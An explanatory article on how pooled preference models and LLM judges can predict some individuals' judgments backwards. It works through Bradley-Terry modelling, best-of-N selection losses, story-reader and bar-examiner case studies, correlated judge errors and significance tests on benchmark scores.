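# Preference models that predict some people's judgments backwards

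## How a preference model can be wrong about one person

A preference model is a machine learning model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Companies that build AI assistants need more human judgments than they can afford to collect, so they collect a sample and use a preference model to predict the rest. OpenAI trained the preference model for InstructGPT, the system that preceded ChatGPT, on comparisons covering about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

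Most preference models are pooled, meaning they learn from many people's choices as if everyone shared the same tastes. Developers usually grade them by their average agreement rate, the share of paired comparisons in which the model and a person pick the same answer. Chance agreement is 50%. A model with a good average can still do no better than chance for some people. For others, it can do consistently worse than chance because it tends to give higher scores to the answers they would reject, which is called a reversal. The more strongly developers optimize an assistant for these reversed scores, the worse it gets for those people.

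### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person chose. Training adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones.

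An LLM judge needs no special training. Someone gives a general-purpose language model instructions, a question and two answers, and asks it for a verdict. A well-known example is the prompt for MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It tells the model to judge impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to end with a letter for the winner or a tie. The prompt does not describe the person who asked the question.

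In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also filter training data by score. In best-of-N selection, which involves no training, the assistant writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Developers now also use LLM judges for much of their evaluation, where the judges' verdicts determine which of two assistants counts as better.

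*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 preference models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them pick the one good answer out of four. The top model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%. The benchmark covers areas such as facts, mathematics and following instructions, where the right answer mostly does not depend on who is asking.

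The same Skywork model did far worse when the better answer depended on the person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the person, called memories, and the other did not. On the 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, Skywork picked the answer they preferred 58.8% of the time, and 52.9% when it also received the memories. Always picking the answer without memories would have scored 55.0%. GPT-5.2, used as a direct judge, scored 58.1%. These figures are averages across the 87 people, so they don't show whether Skywork was mediocre for everyone or accurate for some people and backwards for others.

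### The Bradley-Terry formula and the signed trust coefficient

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In training, each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the scores are adjusted to reduce the total. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the penalties, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

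The formula takes the answers as input, but not the person judging them. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that leads to it. They assume that every answer has a single true value and that each annotator perceives this value plus a personal bias. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers behaves like a new random draw from a fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement with the score is random noise that averages out with enough data.

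The assumption that bias is a random draw fails for someone who wants the opposite of what the score rewards. Where the score is r, this person perceives −r, so their bias is −2r on every answer. Anyone who knows the score can therefore predict the bias.

A small change makes room for this person. Give each person k a number a_k, the signed trust coefficient, and multiply the score gap by it:

P_k(A over B) = sigmoid(a_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

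With a score gap of 1, a coefficient of 1 gives back the 73% of the ordinary formula. A coefficient of 0 gives 50%, whatever the gap. A coefficient of −1 gives 27%, so the person rejects the higher-scored answer about as reliably as the first person accepts it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this form to train simulated robots on comparisons from several experts, some of whom answer backwards. The sign gives the direction of a person's choices relative to the shared score, and the size gives how closely those choices track the gap. (Estimating the coefficient from real choices has difficulties of its own.)

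A small positive coefficient is one way to model an unreliable person. Hosseini and colleagues also describe an older formula, in which a person reports the opposite of what the ordinary model would give at some fixed rate. If that rate is 20%, agreement never rises above 80%, however wide the gap between the answers. Under the signed coefficient, even a person at 0.5 becomes nearly certain to agree once the gap is large enough. The older formula therefore suits people who misclick or stop reading, while the signed coefficient suits people who cannot see much difference between similar answers.

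Multiplying every score by a positive number leaves the answers in the same order, so only the multiplier's sign matters for choosing between them. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate multiplier, or slope, for each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a public collection of rated AI conversations, to convert a pooled model's scores into that person's own ratings. Only one slope was negative, and only slightly. This is some evidence that overall reversals are rare among ordinary raters. But Raj's method pulls every slope towards the average, most strongly for people with few ratings, and a single slope per person cannot show a reversal on one topic.

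### Noise, indifference, reversal and partial reversal

Suppose a pooled model has an average agreement rate of 64%, which is what Raj's model reached on people it had not seen in training. The pooled model could reach that average by agreeing with everyone 64% of the time, or by agreeing with four people in five 70% of the time and with the fifth only 40% of the time.

The model is mostly right about a noisy person's preferences, but the person doesn't always choose according to them. Suppose the model is right about their settled preference on 70% of pairs, and they choose against that preference one time in five. Their measured agreement rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. As long as they choose against their preference less than half the time, these slips move the rate towards 50% but never past it. Slips also make real reversals harder to detect. If the model were right on only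 30% of pairs, the same slips would raise the measured rate to 38%.

This reasoning assumes that the slips are unrelated to the score, which may not be true. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that less consistent raters in one dataset judged content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale.

How consistently a person repeats their own choices limits how well any model can predict those choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again. They picked the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

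If a person's repeated choices on the same pair match 68% of the time, the ceiling for a model lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. If the person picks their favourite with probability p on every pair, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. A perfect model, which always names the favourite, would then be right 80% of the time. If the person is instead certain about 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, their choices still match 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32), but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time.

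For the "much better" pairs, the same calculation gives a range of 74% to 85%. The researchers' reward model reached 72.8% on clear preferences, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% consistency figure. It may have more room to improve than that comparison suggests, though with ten people all of these numbers are rough. Inconsistency also limits how low agreement can fall. If a model predicted people with 68% consistency perfectly backwards, it would still agree with them between 20% and 32% of the time.

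An indifferent person has no preference to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that people give only because they have to give one. One PRISM rater saw the same "Hello" and stock greeting in reply three times, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. No model will predict choices like that with better than 50% accuracy, but the errors do little harm.

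A coefficient near zero can mean either that a person is indifferent or that they have firm tastes unrelated to what the score measures, such as caring only whether an answer is funny. Asking the same questions twice distinguishes the two, because a person with firm tastes will give the same answers again. Only the person with firm tastes needs to be modeled with a different score.

A reversal requires both stable choices and a true agreement rate below 50%. The measured rate can fall below 50% by chance when it is based on only a handful of choices. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports a mean estimated reliability of 0.646 for annotators in the MultiPref dataset, with a tail below 0.4 that the researchers attribute mainly to people who had labelled very little. Any claim of a reversal therefore needs a statistical test. Stable choices also don't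 show why a person and a model disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be perfectly consistent, and a model trained on the first reading could seem to predict the second annotator's choices backwards because the two annotators were answering different questions.

Partial reversals are the easiest to miss. Suppose the model predicts a person's choices correctly on 75% of pairs in most areas, but on only 30% in one genre that makes up a fifth of their questions. Their overall agreement rate would be 66%, better than Raj's average, and a single coefficient for them would be well above zero.

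The memory experiment shows how such a pocket might arise. Given people's memories, the Skywork model picked the personalised answer in 81.1% of pairs, while the people picked it in 45.0%. Someone who always disliked personal details in an answer would agree with the model on about 19% of these pairs, but might agree with it on everything else.

### What optimisation does to a reversal

When a preference model is used only to predict a person's choices, it gets a low accuracy score whether it predicts them backwards or guesses at random. The difference matters once the model is used to select answers, because a model that predicts backwards tends to pick the ones that person likes less.

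If an assistant's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores, best-of-N selection with N = 16 picks an answer that scores, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores and a person's own valuations of the answers are jointly normal, that person's expected gain is 1.77 times the correlation between the two, measured in standard deviations of their own valuations. On average, a person with a correlation of 0.4 gains about 0.71, a person with a correlation of 0 gains nothing, and a person with a correlation of −0.3 loses about 0.53.

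| N | Score of the selected answer | Person at 0.4 | Person at 0 | Person at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.41 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | +0.94 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | +1.13 | 0 | −0.85 |

These correlations correspond to unremarkable agreement rates. Under the same assumptions, and with no slips, a person's agreement rate is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π, which is 63% for a correlation of 0.4 and 40% for −0.3. If a model with that 40% rate, ten points below chance, is used to pick the best of 16 answers, the person would place the chosen answer at about the 30th percentile of what the assistant normally writes, which is worse than a random pick would be on average.

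Noise in a person's choices does no comparable harm at this stage. A person whose underlying valuation correlates 0.4 with the score still gains 0.71 from the selected answer, even if their choices are so erratic that their measured agreement rate is barely above 50%.

The loss grows ever more slowly as N increases, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N when N is large. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rate for the gains when errors are normal. Going from 16 answers to 256 takes sixteen times as much computing and increases the loss from 0.53 to 0.85. If a person's valuations have a lower limit, the paper's results, applied in reverse, imply that a fully reversed score with normal errors eventually leads to the worst answers the assistant can write. When errors have heavy tails, so that answers occasionally get extremely high scores for no good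 reason, extreme scores carry almost no information, and both gains and losses shrink back towards the average.

A partial reversal can do disproportionate damage if it occurs among the highest-scored answers. Gui and colleagues show that the result of best-of-N depends only on how true value varies with an answer's rank, and that at N = 64 about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores. A person may agree with the model about ordinary answers and still dislike its top-scored ones, perhaps because they are all extremely long. In one of their simulations, selection got worse at high N even though the score ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. In their tests on real answers to checkable tasks, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. However, those tests measured correctness, which does not vary from person to person the way taste does.

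RLHF applies the same kind of pressure during training, with a penalty that limits how far the assistant moves from the starting model but doesn't correct the direction. An operator who learns that best-of-N is hurting a particular user can set N to 1 for that user, but the effects of RLHF are in the assistant's weights, which all users share.

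## Story readers and bar examiners whom AI judges contradicted

An average agreement rate can hide a person whose judgments a model predicts backwards, so finding such people requires data on individuals. Two studies from 2026 provide such data, one of seven readers who compared short stories and one of three examiners who marked answers to a Thai bar examination. Each study included someone whose judgments differed sharply from those of nearly every AI judge.

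### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether language models that reason at length before answering also write better fiction. The researchers asked several models to write a story of about 500 words for each of 20 premises, most of them from a Reddit writing forum. They made 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by a non-reasoning model from the same company. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

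Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written each story. For each pair, with no ties allowed, they chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional force and narrative complexity, and then an overall favourite.

The LLM judge rated each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as its choice. The judge combined five set-ups of Llama and Qwen models, one for each quality, chosen because it had best matched human ratings of 97 earlier stories on that quality. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.644 with those human ratings. The researchers note that this figure is probably too high, because they used the same stories to pick the set-ups and to test them.

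The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 new pairs (98.3%), while readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their votes. Readers leaned towards GPT-5 (60.0% of votes at its normal setting and 62.9% at a higher reasoning setting) and away from DeepSeek-R1 (42.9%), though none of these preferences was statistically significant. The judge chose DeepSeek-R1's story in 19 of its 20 pairs.

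Individual readers agreed with the judge between 36.7% and 80% of the time. Because the judge nearly always chose the reasoning story, a reader's agreement rate is close to the share of reasoning stories that the reader chose. The two numbers are identical in the GPT pairs, because the judge chose GPT-5 all 40 times.

| Reader | Times the reader chose GPT-5, out of 40 | Agreement rate with the judge |
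|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 23 | 57.5% |
| 3 | 23 | 57.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 28 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 31 | 77.5% |
| 7 | 36 | 90.0% |

Reader 1 is also the reader who chose the reasoning story in 22 of all 60 pairs (36.7%). Someone choosing by coin toss would land at least that far from 30, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The judge chose the non-reasoning story in one pair, so Reader 1 agreed with it either 21 or 23 times, which changes the 5% to about 3% or 9%. Reader 1 was also the lowest of seven readers, and if seven people chose by coin toss, at least one would choose 22 or fewer reasoning stories about one time in six. The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the judge predicts this reader's choices backwards.

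Even a firm result would show only that Reader 1 tended to prefer the non-reasoning models' stories, because every pair compared two different models. In best-of-N selection, a single model writes all the candidates, and Reader 1 might well agree with the judge about which of 16 GPT-5 stories is best.

The readers' judgments of separate qualities are more informative than their overall choices. In the 40 GPT pairs, Reader 1 found GPT-5's story more emotionally forceful 32 times, but more engaging only 15 times and more authentic only 12 times. The judge favoured GPT-5 on all three qualities in nearly every pair. It therefore agreed with Reader 1 roughly 80% of the time about emotional force but roughly 30% of the time about authenticity, which looks like a partial reversal. Reader 4 chose GPT-5 as more authentic even less often, 10 times out of 40. If each choice were a coin flip, a count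 at least that far from 20 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But this is the lowest of 42 such counts, one for each reader on each question, so it needs to be confirmed with new stories.

### Carelessness or taste

On average, two readers picked the same overall favourite 51.9% of the time, which is about what careless clicking would produce. Differences in taste could also produce that rate, so the researchers looked for signs of carelessness.

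The researchers timed the readers, whose median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest got through about 1,000 words and six questions in under two minutes. The researchers kept this person's answers because the reader was an English major with professional reading experience and worked at a steady pace. Leaving out any one reader moved the overall result by at most 4.1 points, so no single reader drove the average, though this doesn't show that anyone read carefully.

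All seven readers chose the same favourite in three pairs, which the researchers cite as a sign that they could recognise a clear difference. This is weak evidence, because seven people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in 60.

The spread between readers is more convincing. Careless readers should all be near 50%, but in the GPT pairs the seven ranged from 37.5% to 90%. If they had shared the same underlying rate, a spread that wide would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. The difference between Reader 1's rates for emotional force and authenticity also looks deliberate, since random clicking would give similar rates for both.

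The narrator of one GPT-5 story turns out to be a house, speaking to someone who is moving out. Five of the seven readers preferred GPT-4o's story about a girl mourning her brother, and all seven found it more empathetic. Reader 1, one of the five, called the house story "second person, not very engaging/relevant". All five set-ups of the LLM judge favoured the house story on every quality.

The most direct test would be to ask people the same question twice. No reader in the study saw the same story more than once, so nobody knows how often Reader 1 would repeat a choice.

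The researchers think the readers disagreed mainly because they weighted the five qualities differently. Reader 1's overall favourites depended relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while Reader 7's depended on several qualities at once. But different weights can only be part of the explanation, because the readers barely agreed on the qualities themselves. Pairs of readers matched 52.5% of the time on authenticity and 59.2% on empathy, so they must also have perceived the stories differently.

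Sentence length accounts for some of the judge's preference. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Across all 60 pairs, the shorter the reasoning model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more often readers chose its story, with a correlation of 0.59. The judge's scores followed the same pattern, and its engagement ratings correlated 0.70 with shorter sentences. If a reader enjoys long sentences, the judge may well predict their choices backwards, but the researchers related sentence length only to the group's votes, not to each reader's.

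Short sentences can't explain the DeepSeek results, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length. The researchers also considered whether the judge favoured text resembling what its own models would write. They measured how predictable each story was to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge, and the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs. Much of the judge's leaning remains unexplained.

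### The examiner who gave one mark out of ten

Unlike taste in fiction, exam marking has an official standard. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock Thai bar examination with three questions on partnership and company law. The candidates were 42 law students and legal practitioners, plus eight language models that the examiners did not know were included. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council, called A, B and C, all marked the same 15 answers from five candidates. Then 26 LLM judges marked those answers using the same materials as the examiners: the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

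The examiners disagreed over one question. In it, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can demand payment from the company, because section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but, according to the researchers, did not name this section.

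Under the marking rules, an answer with a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if its reasoning is "unusable", 5 or 6 if it is "acceptable", and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The rules don't specify which category applies when a candidate leaves out the key section. Examiner A scored the three answers 1, 1 and 2, Examiner B scored them 7, 7 and 6, and Examiner C scored them 8, 7 and 6.5.

Almost all the LLM judges came closer to B and C. Their average mark for the three answers was at least 5 for 22 of the 26 judges, and between 4.5 and 4.8 for another three. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which the researchers studied most closely, all mentioned section 1023/1 when explaining their marks, so these three had not simply overlooked the problem.

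The table gives the examiners and a selection of the judges. Its correlations cover all 15 answers.

| Rater | Average, 3 disputed answers | Average, other 12 | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1.33 | 5.50 | – | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Examiner B | 6.67 | 6.25 | 0.61 | – | 0.75 |
| Examiner C | 7.17 | 6.08 | 0.43 | 0.75 | – |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6.00 | 5.92 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
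| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.83 | 6.21 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.00 | 6.25 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.33 | 7.41 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.17 | 6.12 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4.50 | 6.29 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 8.17 | 6.28 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.83 | 6.46 | −0.28 | −0.21 | 0.28 |

Across all 26 judges, the median correlation was about 0.4 with A, 0.5 with B and just under 0.6 with C, so overall the judges did not predict A backwards. Only GPT-5.4 Mini correlated negatively with A, and it also correlated negatively with B.

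A's disagreement with B and Claude 4.6 Opus was mostly over the disputed answers. Without them, A's correlation with B rises from 0.61 to 0.88, and A's correlation with Claude 4.6 Opus rises from 0.59 to 0.78. A marked the disputed answers about four points lower than the rest and ranked them near the bottom, while 13 of the 26 LLM judges marked them higher than the rest on average. Those 13 judges therefore partly reversed A's ranking.

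Agreement on the disputed answers is a poor way to choose a judge for A. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A's marks on those answers, but its correlation with A over all 15 answers was only 0.22. Kimi K2.6 had the highest correlation with A, at 0.75, yet gave the disputed answers an average of 5.17.

### Whether Examiner A was wrong

Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both readings as legitimate. Examiner A was consistent across the three answers, gave reasons, and broadly agreed with the other examiners elsewhere. The answer the examiners disagreed on most also has weaknesses beyond a single missing citation. In the English translation, it cites only section 66, on a company's stated purpose, although it does argue that outsiders could not have known about the change of directors.

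A's total of 1 out of 10 is also hard to reconcile with the marking rules, which tell examiners to mark each issue separately when a question has several. This question had two parts worth five marks each, and section 1023/1 matters only to the first. The second part asked whether the company was bound by a contract that its new directors had signed, and the candidate's answer to it closely matches the model answer. A may have thought the reasoning in the second part was worthless too, but A's comment mentions only the missing section.

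B wrote the model answer to this question, which might give B's view extra weight. But the LLM judges marked from that model answer, which could have made them more likely to agree with B. It's not obvious that it did, since the model answer bases the first part of the question on section 1023/1, and a strict marker could cite it in support of A.

A mostly seems to have read the rules differently, and may also have misapplied them. The evidence can't settle this, because A marked each answer once and all three disputed answers concern the same question, so they may reflect a single decision applied three times. If A made a mistake, a developer has no reason to make an LLM judge copy it, but a reader's preference for GPT-4o's stories can't be dismissed as a mistake.

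### A good fit to the average

Developers often choose an LLM judge by how well it matches the average of a group of people. In the Thai study, two of the three examiners favoured the lenient reading, so developers using this method would tend to reject any judge that matched A's view.

An AI judge can predict a group's average rating well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 36 people in China to rate how well different kinds of advertisement would fit at various points in a chatbot's answers. Each person gave 310 ratings from 1 to 5. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of about 0.66 with the average rating. The researchers also compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. GPT-5's scores matched the group average more closely than the ratings of 29 of the 36 people did, and about as closely as the average of two randomly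 chosen people's ratings.

GPT-5 may still have predicted some of these 29 people badly. Suppose nine people rate the placements identically and a tenth rates them in exactly the opposite way. The tenth person's ratings cancel out those of one of the nine, and the average still follows the majority's order. A judge that matches this average perfectly orders the placements correctly for nine people and backwards for the tenth. It would also predict the group better than the tenth person does, so a comparison like GPT-5's would count that person as a success for the judge.

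The same gap exists in less extreme cases. If a judge has a correlation of a with the group average and a person has a correlation of b with it, the correlation between the judge and the person can lie anywhere in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.66 and b = 0.5, the correlation between the judge and the person can range from −0.32 to 0.98. It is ab, or 0.33, if they depart from the average in unrelated ways. It can be negative if they depart from it in opposite directions, for example, if the judge likes short sentences more than most people do and the person likes them less.

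### Why adding judges does not help

A panel of several LLM judges can cancel out random errors, but it can't correct a leaning that the judges share. Suppose nine judges each agree with a certain person 40% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. Their majority vote agrees with that person only 27% of the time, which is worse than any single judge. If all nine always make the same choice, the panel stays at 40%. Majority voting helps when independent judges each agree with the person more than half the time. At 60% each, the panel would reach 73%.

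The judge in the story study was a kind of panel, made up of five set-ups, three of which used the same Llama model. When the researchers tested the set-ups separately, each favoured the reasoning model in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The newest of the judge models, Qwen3.5, favoured it as strongly as the others did, at 97.9%.

Judges from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong together on fewer than one, on average.

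Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. Methods that give more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

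Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models made rather different mistakes from the frontier models, and combining them with six frontier models raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

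These studies count errors against a majority label or a reference answer, so they understate the problem for someone in the minority. When all the judges side with the majority against that person, the studies count every judge as correct. Making the judges' remaining errors more independent would not help someone like Examiner A.

Such a person needs a judge that weighs qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges choose between pairs of answers and, separately, pick which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They often identified the same differences between the answers but weighted them differently, much as the examiners did with section 1023/1. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that mattered most,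 such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the preferences recorded in existing datasets. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Such weights can be negative, so in principle they could reverse a judge's preference for short sentences to match a reader who prefers long ones. But the researchers fitted the weights to whole datasets, so their results don't show whether one person's choices would be enough.

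## When a score below chance is evidence of a reversal

When the sample is small, a preference model can agree with someone only 20% of the time through bad luck, even if it doesn't predict them backwards. The story reader who agreed with the LLM judge on 36.7% of 60 pairs was a borderline case. Two benchmarks from 2026 include even lower scores, but most of these are weaker evidence of a reversal than they look, because they come from few comparisons or because the researchers tested so many models that some were bound to score low by chance.

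### Two poems out of eleven

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in eight genres, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts. A filter removed texts with bad grammar, factual errors or clear departures from the instructions, so that the rest would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

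The researchers tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges. One reward model, Nvidia's AceMath-7B, chose the annotators' preferred text in only 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs and 21.7% of the English script pairs. The paper describes failures like these as "catastrophic".

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in each genre, but it can be worked out from the percentages. A score of 18.2% is two out of eleven, and 20 of the 21 models have Chinese poetry scores that are whole numbers of elevenths, which suggests there are 11 pairs. The same method gives 23 pairs of English scripts. For the LLM judges, the sizes inferred this way for all eight genres add up to exactly 600 in Chinese and 1,200 in English, so they are probably right.

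Eleven pairs is fewer than the paper's stated minimum of 20 per category in each language. That minimum can't be correct for Chinese, because 51 categories of 20 pairs would require 1,020 pairs, and the benchmark has only 600 in Chinese. The minimum probably applies to the two languages combined, since the paper's average of 35.3 pairs per category is the combined total of 1,800 divided by 51, and poetry has 36 pairs across both languages.

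A binomial test measures how unlikely a score of two out of eleven would be if AceMath-7B had guessed at random. Eleven random guesses have 2,048 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. One of them has no right answers, 11 have one and 55 have two, so the probability of two or fewer is 67/2,048, or 3.3%. Nine or more right answers are just as likely, so the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this far from half in either direction, is 6.5%. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, and AceMath-7B's poetry score misses that threshold. Four right answers on 22 pairs would also be a score of 18.2%, but the p-value would be 0.4%.

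### Which low scores survive correction

The 21 models, eight genres and two languages give 336 separate scores. If every model had guessed every time, about 17 of these scores would still have p-values below 5%, and about half of those 17 would be below chance. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.045% for the 112 reward model scores and 0.022% for the 224 LLM judge scores.

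| Model | Texts | Score | Correct pairs | p-value | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Chinese poetry | 18.2% | 2 of 11 | 6.5% | No |
| AceMath-7B | English scripts | 21.7% | 5 of 23 | 1.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English scripts | 17.4% | 4 of 23 | 0.26% | No |
| AceMath-7B | English fiction | 33.9% | About 117 of 345 | Below 0.0001% | Yes |
| OpenAI o3 | Chinese promotional texts | 28.0% | 33 of 118 | 0.0002% | Yes |
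| Doubao-1.6-flash | Chinese promotional texts | 30.5% | 36 of 118 | 0.003% | Yes |
| ByteDance-Seed-1.6 | Chinese promotional texts | 32.2% | 38 of 118 | 0.014% | Narrowly |

Only four scores below 50% survive, and they are closer to 50% than the scores that fail. A score of 33.9% on hundreds of pairs is much stronger evidence of a reversal than a score of 17.4% on 23 pairs.

It's unclear which model scored 33.9% on English fiction, because the paper gives that score for both AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from another company. Their English averages match to a tenth of a point, as do their scores in at least seven of the eight genres, including the 21.7% on scripts. Two different models would hardly ever match this closely over 1,200 pairs, so one row is probably an accidental copy of the other.

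Random labels can't explain the fiction score, since a model tested against them would score about 50%. Another reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 89.6% on English fiction, so the annotators' preferences were predictable. At least one model tended to get them backwards.

On the Chinese promotional texts, all 14 LLM judges scored below 50%. If they had guessed at random and independently, this would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. But the judges evaluated the same pairs and probably share many of their errors, as Kohli's nine judges did, so their scores are much weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

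Ying and colleagues did not test why the judges did so badly on these texts. The judges may have scored orderly writing higher than the annotators did. The annotators were told to give low scores to texts that follow a rigid template, such as starting every paragraph with a subheading. Length may also have contributed. The researchers tried to match the lengths of the texts in each pair, but the preferred Chinese texts had a median length of about 1,340 words, compared with 1,220 for the rejected ones. A judge that scored shorter texts higher would have lost some accuracy.

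An average over models can hide reversals, just as an average over people can. The four reward models that don't write out their reasoning averaged 52.7%, which the researchers describe as indistinguishable from chance. Yet one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far above what luck could explain. AceMath-7B and the Skywork model share a row with a score of 46.8% and a p-value of about 3%.

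### Majority labels and individual annotators

Even the significant scores measure agreement with the majority of a group, which can differ from agreement with its individual members. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the majority of three annotators on 28% of the Chinese promotional pairs. If the annotators had been unanimous on every pair, o3 would also have agreed with each of them 28% of the time. But two annotators are enough for a majority. If the third had sided with o3 on every pair, o3's average agreement with individuals would have been 52%, and if the third had always opposed o3, it would have been 19%.

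The true average is probably somewhere in between. If the third annotator's choices were unrelated to the majority's and to o3's, the average would be about 35%. In that case, o3 must have disagreed with at least one annotator more than half the time. It might have predicted all seven Chinese annotators backwards, or some well and others extremely badly. To find out, someone would have to compare o3's choices with each annotator's own scores, including those for the pairs that the benchmark left out because the annotators disagreed.

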